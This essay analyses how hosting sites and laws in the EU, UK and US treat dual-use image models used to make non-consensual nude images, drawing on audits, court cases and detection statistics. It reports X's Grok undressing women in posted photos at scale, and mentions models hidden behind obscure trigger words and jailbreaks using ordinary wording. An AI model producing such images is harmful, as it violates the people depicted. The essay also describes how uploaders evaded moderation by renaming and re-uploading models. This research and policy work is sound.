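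To find out what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces and logged what visitors submitted. The Spaces edited nothing and gave every visitor a generic error message. In one week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 sorted the requests so that the researchers didn't have to read them all, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

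It classified 73% of the requests (about 789) as sexual. Of those, 83% (about 655) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of the people targeted were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) involved a minor. The other 292 or so requests were for ordinary jobs such as removing a background or restoring an old photograph. Bouchaud and Faddoul later put the share involving children at up to 4.5% of all requests, or about 49.

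Famous people made up only 3.6% of the requests. The rest concerned people a celebrity detector would not recognise, although the researchers could not tell how many of them were real and how many were AI-generated.

These are shares of requests, and the share of visitors who wanted such pictures may be quite different. The researchers deliberately kept no accounts or addresses, so a visitor who reworded a request after each error message would count several times. Bouchaud and Semenzin treat 73% as a lower bound on the explicit content such Spaces process, because they had not advertised theirs as sexual. That is reasonable for Spaces that do advertise sexual content, but less convincing for the average photo editor on the site. Somebody who wants a background removed can use Gemini or ChatGPT, so Hugging Face is likely to get a disproportionate share of people whom other services turn away.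 Even if the true figure were half as high, more than a third of the requests would be sexual.

A purpose-based rule would have allowed these Spaces, because a moderator who examined them in context would have found nothing wrong. The researchers had labelled them as image editors, included nothing that suggested nudity, and added a notice telling users not to submit personal information or content to which they held no rights. GitHub recommends similar disclaimers for risky code. The Spaces nevertheless received several hundred requests to undress people within a week.

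Elsewhere on the site, a simple search for demos tagged as adult content turned up tools made for undressing people in photographs. Users had also published comparisons that scored undressing services on how well they preserved the person's face. Hugging Face could have removed all of this under a purpose-based rule like GitHub's, and its own policy already prohibits sexual content without consent. The audit supports capability-based rules mainly because of the unmarked editors, whose names and descriptions don't reveal their function.

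### Why judge by function

The argument for capability-based rules depends on three claims: that harm follows from what a project can do, whatever its maker says about it; that a host can test for this; and that refusing the projects that fail the test prevents more harm than it causes.

Two versions of Stable Diffusion provide some evidence that harm depends on what a model can do. Stability AI released the first in August 2022, after training it on web pictures that included a substantial amount of pornography. It released the second in November, after filtering adult material out of the training data. *Video Deepfake Abuse* searched Civitai for images from each version, using three words associated with nudity, and got at least 179,345 hits for the first and 128 for the second.

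That comparison exaggerates the effect, because far fewer people used the second version at all. The same study counted 0.49 sexual fine-tuned models for every non-sexual one with the first version and 0.20 with the second, so the ratio fell by more than half. The filtering also caused some of the second version's unpopularity. People on Reddit wrote that they had abandoned it because it couldn't draw nudes, and many users apparently went back to the first version, which still could.

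When a platform removes apps by their advertised purpose, apps that can do the same thing but are marketed differently can stay available. Apple and Google have begun to remove apps that they find marketed for undressing people. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) looked at ordinary face-swap apps. They found 420 in the two stores and could test 155. None of the apps described itself as a tool for making nudes. The researchers tried to use each one to put a clothed person's face onto a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated images that varied the sex and skin tone. No technical safeguard stopped them in 70% of the apps, including 80% of those from Apple's store and 59% of those from Google's.

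Daffalla and colleagues did not measure use, so their finding that a function is available doesn't show how often people abuse it. Most people with a face-swap app presumably use it for jokes. But in at least one well-documented case, people abused a general tool on a large scale even though the function wasn't advertised. In the winter of 2025–26, users of X found that the platform's AI model, Grok, would undress women in posted photographs. *Video Deepfake Abuse* puts the peak at 7,751 sexualised images an hour, and Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimate of 6,700.

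A host can test Spaces for the function more easily than some other projects, because Spaces are running programs. After the audit, some people objected that Hugging Face couldn't check them automatically, because each Space runs whatever code its author wrote. Bouchaud and Faddoul replied that 83% of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces use the same framework, Gradio, which lets another program send them requests. They ran a test and found several Spaces that would undress an arbitrary person. They concede that the test would miss some abuse. It doesn't cover requests that sexualise a person who stays dressed, or pictures of celebrities that a model draws from a name alone, with no photograph to compare.

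Testing some functions can itself break the law. If a moderator suspects that somebody has fine-tuned an image model on pictures of child abuse, asking the model for such a picture would create illegal material. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) therefore proposes examining the model's internal numbers and processes without generating an image. The method is still a proposal, and the paper recommends controlled experiments to test it. An ordinary test could also miss the capability if the uploader trained the model to respond only to an obscure code word.

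### Editors that share the banned function

The strongest objection to these rules is that they would also block legitimate uses. Seven of the nine popular editors could undress a person, and it would be hard to find a good general editor that lacks that ability. Undressing tools use inpainting, in which a model fills in a chosen part of a picture. Photoshop offers the same technique as "generative fill", and people use inpainting to restore photographs or mock up clothes for a shop. An editor that can put a different coat on someone has most of what it needs to remove the coat. If Hugging Face strictly banned editors that can undress people, it would have to remove most of its leading image editors, and the 292 ordinary requests in the experiment would fail along with the abusive ones.

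The test cannot detect consent either. Bouchaud and Semenzin say they do not object to erotic material as such, which people can make legitimately and with everyone's consent. The test gives the same result, a sexual picture with a matching face, whether an adult performer edits her own photograph or a stranger edits it. Better measurement would not help, since the two pictures might be identical.

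One response is to ban a narrower function, as Civitai did. A model that can only depict one named actress has no general use that a ban would remove. But a narrow ban would still allow the unmarked editors, and people sent the requests in the experiment to that kind of tool. A narrower ban removes fewer legitimate projects but misses more of the abuse.

Daffalla and colleagues instead conclude from their results that platforms and lawmakers should require safety filters in dual-use image apps but let the face-swap function stay. Bouchaud and Semenzin similarly ask Hugging Face for better moderation. Under this approach, the host decides whether to require a safeguard based on what the project can do, and keeps the project up if the safeguard works. That seems right for an app or a Space, where the filter runs on a machine the user doesn't control. A nudity filter would refuse the performer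 too, but she would lose only one feature, and everyone else would keep the editor. The approach is much weaker for downloadable weights, because the person who downloads them can switch off an external filter.

A host also has to consider whether refusing a tool would only move the harm to another site. *Video Deepfake Abuse* calls this objection the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and rejects it by analogy with piracy. It cites research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, although determined people could still find free copies. It adds that making the tools harder to get may help particularly because a substantial share of the people who make fake nudes are minors.

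The analogy is only partly helpful, because someone who can't find a film for free can lawfully pay to watch it, while there is no lawful way to get a fake nude of a classmate. A would-be abuser can only give up or look elsewhere, and the piracy figures don't show how many will do each. They do support the more modest claim that extra effort puts some people off.

### Thirty thousand false alarms

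Even a very accurate test can flag mostly harmless models when a host applies it to every model. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of Hugging Face's 3 million models are harmful, and that a test flags 99% of the harmful models and clears 99% of the harmless ones. It would find 990 of the harmful models and miss 10. It would also flag 1% of the 2,999,000 harmless models, or 29,990. Of the roughly 31,000 flagged models, about one in 31 would be harmful.

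The general formula makes the cause clear. Let p be the share of models that are harmful, s the share of harmful models that the test flags, and c the share of harmless ones that it clears. Then the share of alarms that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

Only one in 3,000 of these models is harmful, so most alarms come from harmless models even though the test wrongly flags very few of them. For half of the alarms to be correct, the test would have to clear about 99.97% of harmless models.

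If Hugging Face automatically deleted every flagged model, it would remove thirty harmless projects for each harmful one. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each flagged model, the work would take more than 5,000 hours, close to a year's work for three people. Based on rounded totals, the site also added roughly 100,000 models between July and September 2026, and those would produce about a thousand more false alarms.

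Screening a smaller group makes the alarms much more reliable. If all 1,000 harmful models were among 10,000 image models and the host tested only those, it would still catch 990, but only 90 of the 9,000 harmless ones would fail by mistake, so about 92% of the alarms would be correct. A host could also start with the most popular tools, as AI Forensics did, because wrongly passing or failing one of them affects more people. Uploaders could avoid the test by filing a model under another category, so the host would need a way to notice.

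Screening a smaller group of projects does not solve the problem of general image editors. If a test flags an editor that can digitally undress people, the result is correct even if thousands of visitors use the editor to restore photographs. The host still has to decide whether to keep the editor, and a more accurate test would not settle that decision.

### The hosts' terms compared

Hosts combine several tests in their written terms, often on the same page. GitHub judges AI tools by purpose, but it judges code and guides by effect when it prohibits posting those that "facilitate" violent extremism. Hugging Face's clause on sexual content, which ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* reproduces, depends on consent and on whether people use the content to harass someone.

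Hugging Face requires uploaders to minimise the risk of child abuse and pro-terror material. eSafety reports that the company added this duty after the regulator raised concerns about compliance. As worded in ConductAtlas' archive, the duty covers any content that "could be used" to generate such material, which includes nearly any capable image model. Capability determines which projects the clause covers, but compliance depends on the uploader taking "appropriate steps", which the clause does not specify.

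Companies that run models for customers can regulate use directly, because each request passes through their machines. Stability AI forbids its users to generate NCII, according to ConductAtlas' summary of its policy, and from July 31, 2025 it prohibited all sexually explicit output. Civitai, which hosts models, announced in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it was withdrawing Stability AI's core models from its own image generator to comply.

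| Company | What the clause restricts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Projects "designed for" making NCII, child abuse material or extremist propaganda with AI tools, or that encourage it | Purpose, stated or inferred from context |
| GitHub | Using the site to support unlawful attacks that cause technical harms | Actual use, with an exemption for an earlier dual-use purpose |
| GitHub | Code, scripts and guides that "facilitate" violent extremism | Capability, if read literally |
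| Hugging Face | Content "designed to" damage systems or break into them | Purpose, as built in |
| Hugging Face | Content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code" | Capability or purpose, depending on the reading |
| Hugging Face | Sexual content that people use for harassment or create without explicit consent | Actual use and consent |
| Hugging Face | Content that "could be used" to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material | Safeguards, with capability as the trigger |
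| Civitai | Any model or image based on a real person | Capability, as a banned function |
| Stability AI | Generating NCII or, since July 2025, any sexually explicit content | Actual use |

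## How laws draw the same line

Many of the words in these policies also appear in laws about older tools. Legislators and judges had already argued over when to punish someone for supplying password crackers, video recorders or file-sharing software that other people misused. Hosts must obey these laws, whatever their own terms allow.

### Hacking tools and the word "primarily"

The Convention on Cybercrime is a Council of Europe treaty that opened for signature in Budapest in 2001 and that the United States has joined. Article 6 requires member states to punish people who make or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" offences such as breaking into a computer or damaging its data. This applies only if the supplier acts "without right" and intends somebody to use the program for such an offence. The article exempts lawful purposes such as "the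 authorised testing or protection of a computer system".

In the treaty's official commentary, the drafters explained why they rejected two simpler tests. Prosecutors could hardly ever have proved a case if the treaty covered only tools designed exclusively for crime. If it covered every tool a criminal could use, only the supplier's intent would have separated a crime from ordinary work. The drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise and expected it to exclude most dual-use tools.

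Germany's version of the offence covers programs whose purpose is to commit a computer crime. In 2009 the head of a security firm, a university teacher and a Linux user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that they could no longer work safely. The court refused to hear the complaints because it thought the three faced no real risk of prosecution. It held that somebody must have written or modified the program intending to use it for crime, and that this intention must show outwardly. A program that is merely suitable for crime is not covered. On this reading, the offence plainly covers publishing a kit for building ransomware but not publishing Metasploit.

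Hugging Face's clause on content "designed to" damage or break into systems is stricter than the treaty because it omits the word "primarily" and does not require criminal intent. An exploit-writing model for penetration testers could therefore break Hugging Face's rules even if it is lawful in every country that follows Article 6.

### DVDs, video recorders and file sharing

US copyright law has two tests for tools, and they pull in opposite directions.

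Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids trafficking in a tool if it is "primarily designed or produced for the purpose of circumventing" copy protection, if it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" other than circumvention, or if its supplier markets it for circumvention. Any one of these is enough, so advertising can make it illegal to distribute a program even if it has many honest users.

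The best-known case concerned DeCSS, a short program that decrypted DVDs. Eric Corley's hacker magazine, *2600*, posted it in 1999, and eight film studios sued. The defence argued that DeCSS was written so that people could play their own DVDs on Linux, which had no licensed player. Judge Lewis Kaplan considered this irrelevant because decrypting DVDs was all the program did. He ordered Corley to remove both the code and links to copies elsewhere. An appeals court upheld the order in 2001, although it accepted that computer code is a form of speech.

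The statutory test is purpose, but Kaplan inferred the program's purpose from its function, as a moderator can with DeepNude. This method is much less useful for youtube-dl, which the record industry targeted under section 1201 in a 2020 complaint to GitHub, because the program downloads both music videos and freely licensed lectures.

The Supreme Court had already set a more generous test for ordinary copying tools. Universal and Disney sued Sony because people recorded films on its Betamax machines. In 1984 the Court ruled five to four that Sony was not liable for selling them, since the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", chiefly recording a programme to watch later. Like a ban on capabilities, the Sony test judges a tool by what it can do, but it can protect a tool that has a legitimate use, even if many owners misuse it, where a ban would prohibit the tool because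 of its most harmful use.

Grokster, a file-sharing company, relied on the Sony ruling in 2005 and lost. It gave away software that people used mostly to copy music and films, and a statistician working for the studios found that nearly 90% of the files available were copyrighted. The Court did not decide whether the remaining lawful use was substantial enough to protect the company. It ruled unanimously that a company is liable if it distributes a tool "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". The evidence of this aim included efforts to win over former users of Napster, an earlier service that courts had shut down for infringement. GitHub's clause on AI tools that "encourage" or "promote" a banned use works similarly.

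The companies had also made no attempt to filter out copyrighted files. The justices counted this as supporting evidence, but added in a footnote that a missing filter could not create liability by itself if the product had substantial lawful uses. In March 2026, in a case between Sony's music business and the internet provider Cox, the Court held that a supplier is not liable just for continuing to serve customers it knows are pirating. It is liable only if it encourages the infringement or offers something tailored to it.

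The Sony and Grokster decisions govern copyright only. A woman suing the maker of a face-swap program over a fake nude could cite them as an analogy, but no court would be bound to follow them.

### Britain's offences for tools made for one harm

Hardly any of this caution makes sense for tools that generate child sexual abuse (CSA) images, because they have no lawful users. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to build, alter, possess or supply a "thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images", with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" can be a program, a data file or a service, so model weights count.

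Prosecutors do not have to show that the tool is "primarily" for abuse images or that its owner meant to use it. The words "made or adapted" are the main limit on what the law covers. *Online Safety*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes one target as AI models optimised to produce such material. Someone who fine-tunes an open image model on abuse pictures has adapted it, even if he uploads the result under a neutral name. The company that released the original model has not made or adapted it for that use, even though the model could be turned to it.

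A person who only possesses or shares the file has a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. Investigators, the intelligence services and Ofcom, the communications regulator, have separate defences.

Peers had also considered a duty based on risk. An amendment in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), a record of the Lords debate in March, would have required online services, including language models, to assess how likely people were to use them to make such images. Services supervised by Ofcom would have had two working days to report a risk and 14 days to agree on steps to reduce it. The enacted section has no such duty. The Act received Royal Assent on April 29, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), but as of late July ministers had not set a date for this offence to take effect.

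A related offence did come into force on June 29. Another section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply something "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", meaning fake intimate images of a person. The maximum sentence is three years, and possession alone is not covered. The test is whether a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances", would think the accused was making or supplying it for that use. The accused's private motive matters little, which makes the test similar to GitHub's review of a project "in context". Of the three identical face-swap repositories, a reasonable person would probably conclude that the one linking to a forum for fake nudes was for that use and the one for dubbing films was not. The one with no README could be judged either way, depending on what else a jury learned about its owner.

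Consent is relevant only to a defence, for which the accused must prove that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool on someone who had not agreed. The maker of an editing tool for consenting adult performers therefore commits the offence unless they can show working precautions, and a line in the terms of use is unlikely to count as one. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduced guidance for police in October, though it has no legal force of its own.

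### Europe's test of safeguards

The EU has gone further and applied a safeguard-based rule to general tools by amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amending regulation dates from July 8, 2026, and entered into force on July 27 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The new ban has applied since December 2 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

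The final text, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, adds two prohibited AI practices to Article 5. Nobody may place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The same ban applies to systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material.

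Read alone, those two points would outlaw most good image editors. A further paragraph narrows them, so that a provider, meaning the person or company that supplies the system under its own name, breaks the ban in only two situations:

- Making the material is "the intended purpose of the AI system". The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, including in instructions and advertising, so a model card can be evidence here.
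- The system's design, training or capabilities make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" it. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

The second situation combines two tests from earlier in this debate. A system's capability determines whether it needs protection, and the provider may supply a system that needs it only if the protection is in place. In Grokster, the US Supreme Court declined to infer liability from a missing filter, but an EU authority can come close to doing so.

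Lawmakers explained their choices in the regulation's preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Recital 12 lists safeguards that might count, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This is a weaker standard than "reliably prevent" in the article itself. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, so a strict authority could hold a provider to the article's wording.

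Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. Someone who restores old photographs with a poorly protected editor does not break it. The AI Act also exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity (amended text marked up by Osborne Clarke, 2026). A pupil who undresses a classmate's photograph is therefore subject to national criminal law, not the Act. A separate 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise publishing such fakes by June 2027.

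National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, do most of the enforcement. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The limit is normally the higher figure, but for small and medium-sized firms it is the lower one (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). In the week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*).

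### A photo editor that people can only download

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a general photo editor on Hugging Face but doesn't run the model in a Space or any other online service. The model card describes retouching and product photography. If a user supplies a photograph of a person and asks in one plain sentence for the person to be undressed, the model does it, as did seven of the nine popular editors that AI Forensics audited.

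Giving the model away does not by itself take the company outside the AI Act. Supplying free software can still be a commercial activity under the Act, and the exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Article 5. A hobbyist with no business behind the upload has a better argument that the Act does not apply.

It is less clear whether the upload is an "AI system". The ban covers systems, and a recital of the original 2024 Act explains that a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A bare file of weights might fall outside the ban on that reading. However, most repositories also include code for running the model. Recital 12 of the amendment also mentions "open-source releases" in discussing how providers should correct misuse, so lawmakers evidently did not think every download was exempt. A court could reasonably decide either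 way for weights alone, and the decision would matter a great deal to Hugging Face, where people mostly publish weights.

The editor's intended purpose is innocent, but its use to undress people in images is foreseeable, since people have misused editors this way for years. Users can also reproduce the result with one sentence and without modifying the editor. If the editor is a system, compliance therefore depends on the company's safeguards, and a company with none has broken the ban.

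Most of the safeguards in recital 12 require the provider to control the running model, which this company doesn't. It can ship an output filter with the weights, but users can often remove the filter by changing a line or two of code. Under the recital, providers should account for foreseeable circumvention that falls short of a "significant technical modification", and the company would have trouble arguing that such a small edit is one. A removable filter is therefore probably not enough on its own.

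Refusal training and cleaned training data, which Stability AI used for its second version of Stable Diffusion, are more promising because they change the model's weights. Further training can undo either measure. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of pictures looks like a significant technical modification, and the company could fairly argue that someone else is responsible for the result. But a user may only have to download a small adapter that a stranger has already trained, which takes a minute and no skill. The regulation does not settle whether the significance of the modification depends on the work that went into the adapter or on how little the user does.

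AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies automated systems, raised this worry in April, before the text was final. It argued that open-source providers who take appropriate precautions should not be held responsible when third parties misuse or jailbreak their systems (trick a model past its restrictions). Lawmakers accepted part of this argument. Providers need to take only reasonable measures and don't have to plan for major alterations. But a jailbreak that uses only a cleverly worded request doesn't alter the system, so a provider whose editor can be jailbroken with well-known wording is still exposed to liability.

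Correction is also awkward because the company can replace the files with a safer version and ask hosts to remove the old one, but it cannot reach copies that people already have. Recital 12 requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, so replacing the files would probably be enough.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers a model released in 2024. The Act defines placing on the market as the first supply in the EU, which for that model happened long before the ban. The developer might argue that it has done nothing forbidden since December 2. An authority might answer that the developer still offers the file for download, and that lawmakers did not exempt older systems from Article 5.

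The Commission may resolve some of this in its guidelines on the ban. It has published a draft and is taking comments until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report. As the law is now written, a company that releases an editor without safeguards, along with code to run it, is taking a serious legal risk. A company that cleans its training data, trains the model to refuse and tests the result has a good defence.

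### Hosts that do not know what they store

Each of these laws treats the maker, the host and the user differently.

| Law | Maker or supplier | Host storing another person's upload | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime convention, Article 6 | Liable if they intend criminal use | Liable only with the same intent | Liable for possession with criminal intent, though countries may opt out |
| US section 1201 | Liable whatever the motive | At risk, because the ban covers anyone who "provides" the tool | Separate ban on breaking access controls |
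| Sony and Grokster | Liable if they promote infringement | Liable if it promotes infringement itself | Liable for the copying |
| UK offence on child abuse image generators | Liable | Exempt until it knows, then must remove promptly | Liable for possession |
| UK offence on intimate image generators | Liable unless they took all reasonable steps | Exempt until it knows, then must remove promptly | Separate offence of creating the image |
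| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Liable for intended purpose or missing safeguards | Probably not liable unless it is itself the provider | Liable if acting professionally and for that purpose |

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is usually not liable for what a user stores if it has no actual knowledge that the content is illegal and removes it quickly after learning that it is. The AI Act leaves this protection in place, and neither law requires hosts to search everything they store. Anyone can send a notice about content, but the notice gives the host actual knowledge only if a diligent host could see that the content is illegal "without a detailed legal examination".

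That condition works well for a repository that advertises undressing but badly for the photo editor. To know that the editor is illegal, Hugging Face would have to decide whether the weights are a system, whether an adapter is a significant modification and whether the safeguards match the state of the art. A complaint that the editor "lacks safeguards" probably doesn't give Hugging Face knowledge in the legal sense. It could then leave the editor up until an authority issues an order, even if the company that uploaded the editor is breaking the law.

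A host can also lose protection by taking too active a part. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2011 that eBay could not rely on an earlier version of this rule for listings it had helped sellers to optimise or promote. In a 2021 case about YouTube, it added that automatic search and recommendations do not by themselves remove a host's protection. Hugging Face's trending page therefore probably doesn't either. Its Spaces are harder to classify, because Hugging Face's machines not only store the uploader's model but also run it and return the new picture.

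The Commission has used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether undressing apps are available through their services and what they have done about them, Techkoll reported. GitHub and Hugging Face were not on that list.

American hosts have more protection against most claims. Section 230 of the Communications Act, enacted in 1996, bars anyone from treating a host as the "publisher or speaker" of what its users supply. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that this protected AOL from a suit by Kenneth Zeran over hoax advertisements that carried his telephone number, even though he had told AOL about them. A host can therefore know about a harmful project, leave it up and still defeat most civil suits over it. The immunity does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property, and it is doubtful whether it covers a picture that a model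 generates on the host's own machines.

Copyright has a separate rule, in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, that works more like the European one. It protects a host from liability if the host does not know of the infringement and removes the material promptly after a proper notice. But section 512 refers to copyright infringement, and supplying a tool that breaks copy protection is a separate violation under section 1201. A host that receives a complaint about such a tool can't be sure that removing it, or restoring it after the tool's owner objects, will protect the host from a lawsuit.

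The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish a real or AI-made intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It also created the first federal duty to remove such images. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is not liable, so it has little reason to refuse a doubtful request.

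The duty covers "visual depictions", and a model isn't one. If someone uploads an adapter trained to produce nudes of a particular woman, with sample pictures on its model card, she can demand that the host remove the pictures, but the Act gives her no right to have the adapter removed.

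## What renaming and re-uploading do to each rule

Under most of these laws, a host becomes responsible once it knows about a particular upload. If it removes that upload, someone can upload the same file under another name the next day. Whether the host's staff recognise the file depends on what their rule requires them to check.

The owner of the face-swap repository that links to a forum for fake nudes could delete the links, pick a more neutral name and write a README about film production. A moderator would then have little evidence against the project, though the program would make the same pictures as before. A purpose-based rule that relies on names and descriptions would now allow code that it previously banned. GitHub's moderators are harder to mislead because they can also consider how a project is configured and how its maintainers help users, but the owner controls much of that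 too. A capability-based rule would treat the code as it did before the changes.

### From Civitai to Hugging Face

The largest documented case began in May 2025, when Civitai's users started organising on Discord, a chat service, after the site indicated that payment companies were forcing it to change its rules. They sped up once it announced its ban on models of real people. When 404 Media reported on the effort that July, the Discord channel had hundreds of members, who were still finding deleted models and re-uploading them to Hugging Face. Some shared a program, also hosted on Hugging Face, that copied models across in batches.

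On Civitai, such models were almost always named after the woman they depicted. The copies on Hugging Face had names like "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity didn't find them. The archivists therefore built an index on a separate website, where each model had a page with its real name, sample pictures and links to the copies. This put all the evidence of purpose on a site that Hugging Face didn't run.

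Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. More than a week after that report, Transformer sent the company links to the models it had found, and Hugging Face removed some of them. A video model that referred to a film an actress made at 15 stayed up. Transformer also found that Hugging Face had not banned a few accounts that seemed to have uploaded much of the archive, including one whose owner mentioned the project in their profile. Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said the team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked for reports.

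The two outlets disagreed about whether the uploads broke any rule. 404 Media found nothing in Hugging Face's policy that explicitly forbade models of real people, and noted that two of the copied models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom somebody might want to mock. Transformer thought its examples plainly violated the ban on sexual content created without consent. Both may be right, because they were describing different files. Most of Transformer's adapters had file names or descriptions that tied them to particular pornographic image generators, while a file called "Test model" gives a moderator no such evidence.

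A neutral name can still fail to hide a model's purpose if the uploader is careless. The video model's owner, for example, had stored it among openly pornographic ones. Transformer also found a sexual model of a teenage-looking actress that had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, so it was uploaded before Civitai's ban and was not a consequence of it.

Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, the Zurich researchers whose spreadsheet listed the deleted models, found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them, about a tenth, on Hugging Face, and other copies exist elsewhere. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) followed links posted between late January and early March 2026 on a 4chan board for sexual image requests. The links led to 1,451 models whose publishers described them as sexual, and 98.7%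 of these were in one public archive. Nearly all the models in the archive had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63% had been deleted from those sites at least once.

Cui and colleagues conclude that hosts should focus on stopping harmful models before publication, since deleting them afterwards achieves so little. Their figures support this less strongly than they seem to, because the sample included only links that still worked and so excluded models that had disappeared for good. The 63% is the share of surviving models that a host once deleted, and the share of deleted models that survive could be much lower.

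People who share the resulting pictures also move when a site closes. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how many members of a Reddit deepfake group went to the site MrDeepFakes after Reddit banned the group in 2018. MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, when a company it depended on withdrew its service. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compares the deepfake sections of three other forums with their sections for other kinds of pornography, and finds that people shared and requested more fakes after the closure. The study treats the closure and the Take It Down Act as a single shock because the site closed just as the Act was about to pass. Total activity could also have fallen even though it rose on these three forums.

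### Projects that came back to GitHub

Some projects return to GitHub because their owners have done what it asked. NCOSE (2024), a letter from an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, describes one such case. GitHub suspended one of the most popular interfaces for Stable Diffusion in late 2022 because it provided small add-on files that helped people make sexual pictures of subjects who looked like minors, then reinstated it in early 2023 after its owner removed the links. The interface could still run those files for anyone who found them elsewhere.

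GitHub had also asked the maintainer of DeepFaceLab to remove links. In October 2024, NCOSE's *An Ecosystem of Exploitation* reported that GitHub had since removed DeepFaceLab itself and several other repositories.

One face-swap add-on came back with a nudity detector, which the developer says is there "to not violate GitHub rules". According to a copy of its README kept by ComfyDeploy, a service that runs such add-ons, the program is based on a version that had been "blocked". GitHub's written rule doesn't mention safeguards, so the developer seems to have treated a purpose-based rule as a safeguard-based one. Adding the detector is a better response than changing the name, because the program will now reject nude photographs from casual users.

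Other users re-upload code without trying to satisfy the host. In 2024 Nintendo complained to GitHub about Yuzu, a program for playing Nintendo Switch games on other machines. According to PC Gamer's *Nintendo keeps playing DMCA whack-a-mole with Yuzu Switch emulator copies on GitHub*, GitHub applied one copyright notice to 8,535 repositories. It could do this because it keeps a record of forks, the copies that users make with the site's own copying function. It acted against the whole network of forks because the network had more than 100 repositories and Nintendo alleged that most of them infringed to the same extent. If someone downloads the code and uploads it as a new project, that copy doesn't appear in the record.

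Malware distributors return faster and in greater numbers. The Hacker News (2026) described a network of GitHub accounts offering supposed game cheats and bots that steal from anyone who installs them. GitHub had already taken down about 500 repositories in an earlier wave. In the new wave, the accounts gave one another around 340,000 stars, GitHub's mark of approval. At about 200 stars per repository, that works out to some 1,700 repositories, more than three times as many as GitHub had removed.

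### Signals that survive

A host can judge a project by more than its name. It loses some evidence when an uploader renames the project, some when a new account uploads the same file, and some when a developer trains the model further.

| Signal | Rename | Same file, new account | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and description | Lost | Lost unless the uploader repeats them | Lost unless the uploader repeats them |
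| Links and neighbouring files | Survive | Lost unless the uploader brings them along | Survive in the same repository |
| Uploader's account | Survives | Lost | Survives if the uploader keeps it |
| Host's record of forks | Survives | Lost | Survives within the fork |
| Hash of the file | Survives | Survives | Lost |
| Parent model, as the uploader states it | Survives | Lost unless the uploader repeats it | Lost unless the uploader repeats it |
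| Parent model, worked out from the weights | Survives | Survives | Usually survives |
| Tested behaviour | Survives | Survives | Needs a new test |

The uploader's account is useful because a small number of people do much of the uploading. This was true on Hugging Face, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's (ISD) *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found a similar pattern among websites that digitally undress people in photographs. A few clusters of operators often run these sites and share hosting and branding. Operators who want customers also have a reason to keep names recognizable. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* found that new versions of removed tools often draw on the notoriety of the old ones. The Civitai archivists could rename more thoroughly because they weren't selling anything and had an index.

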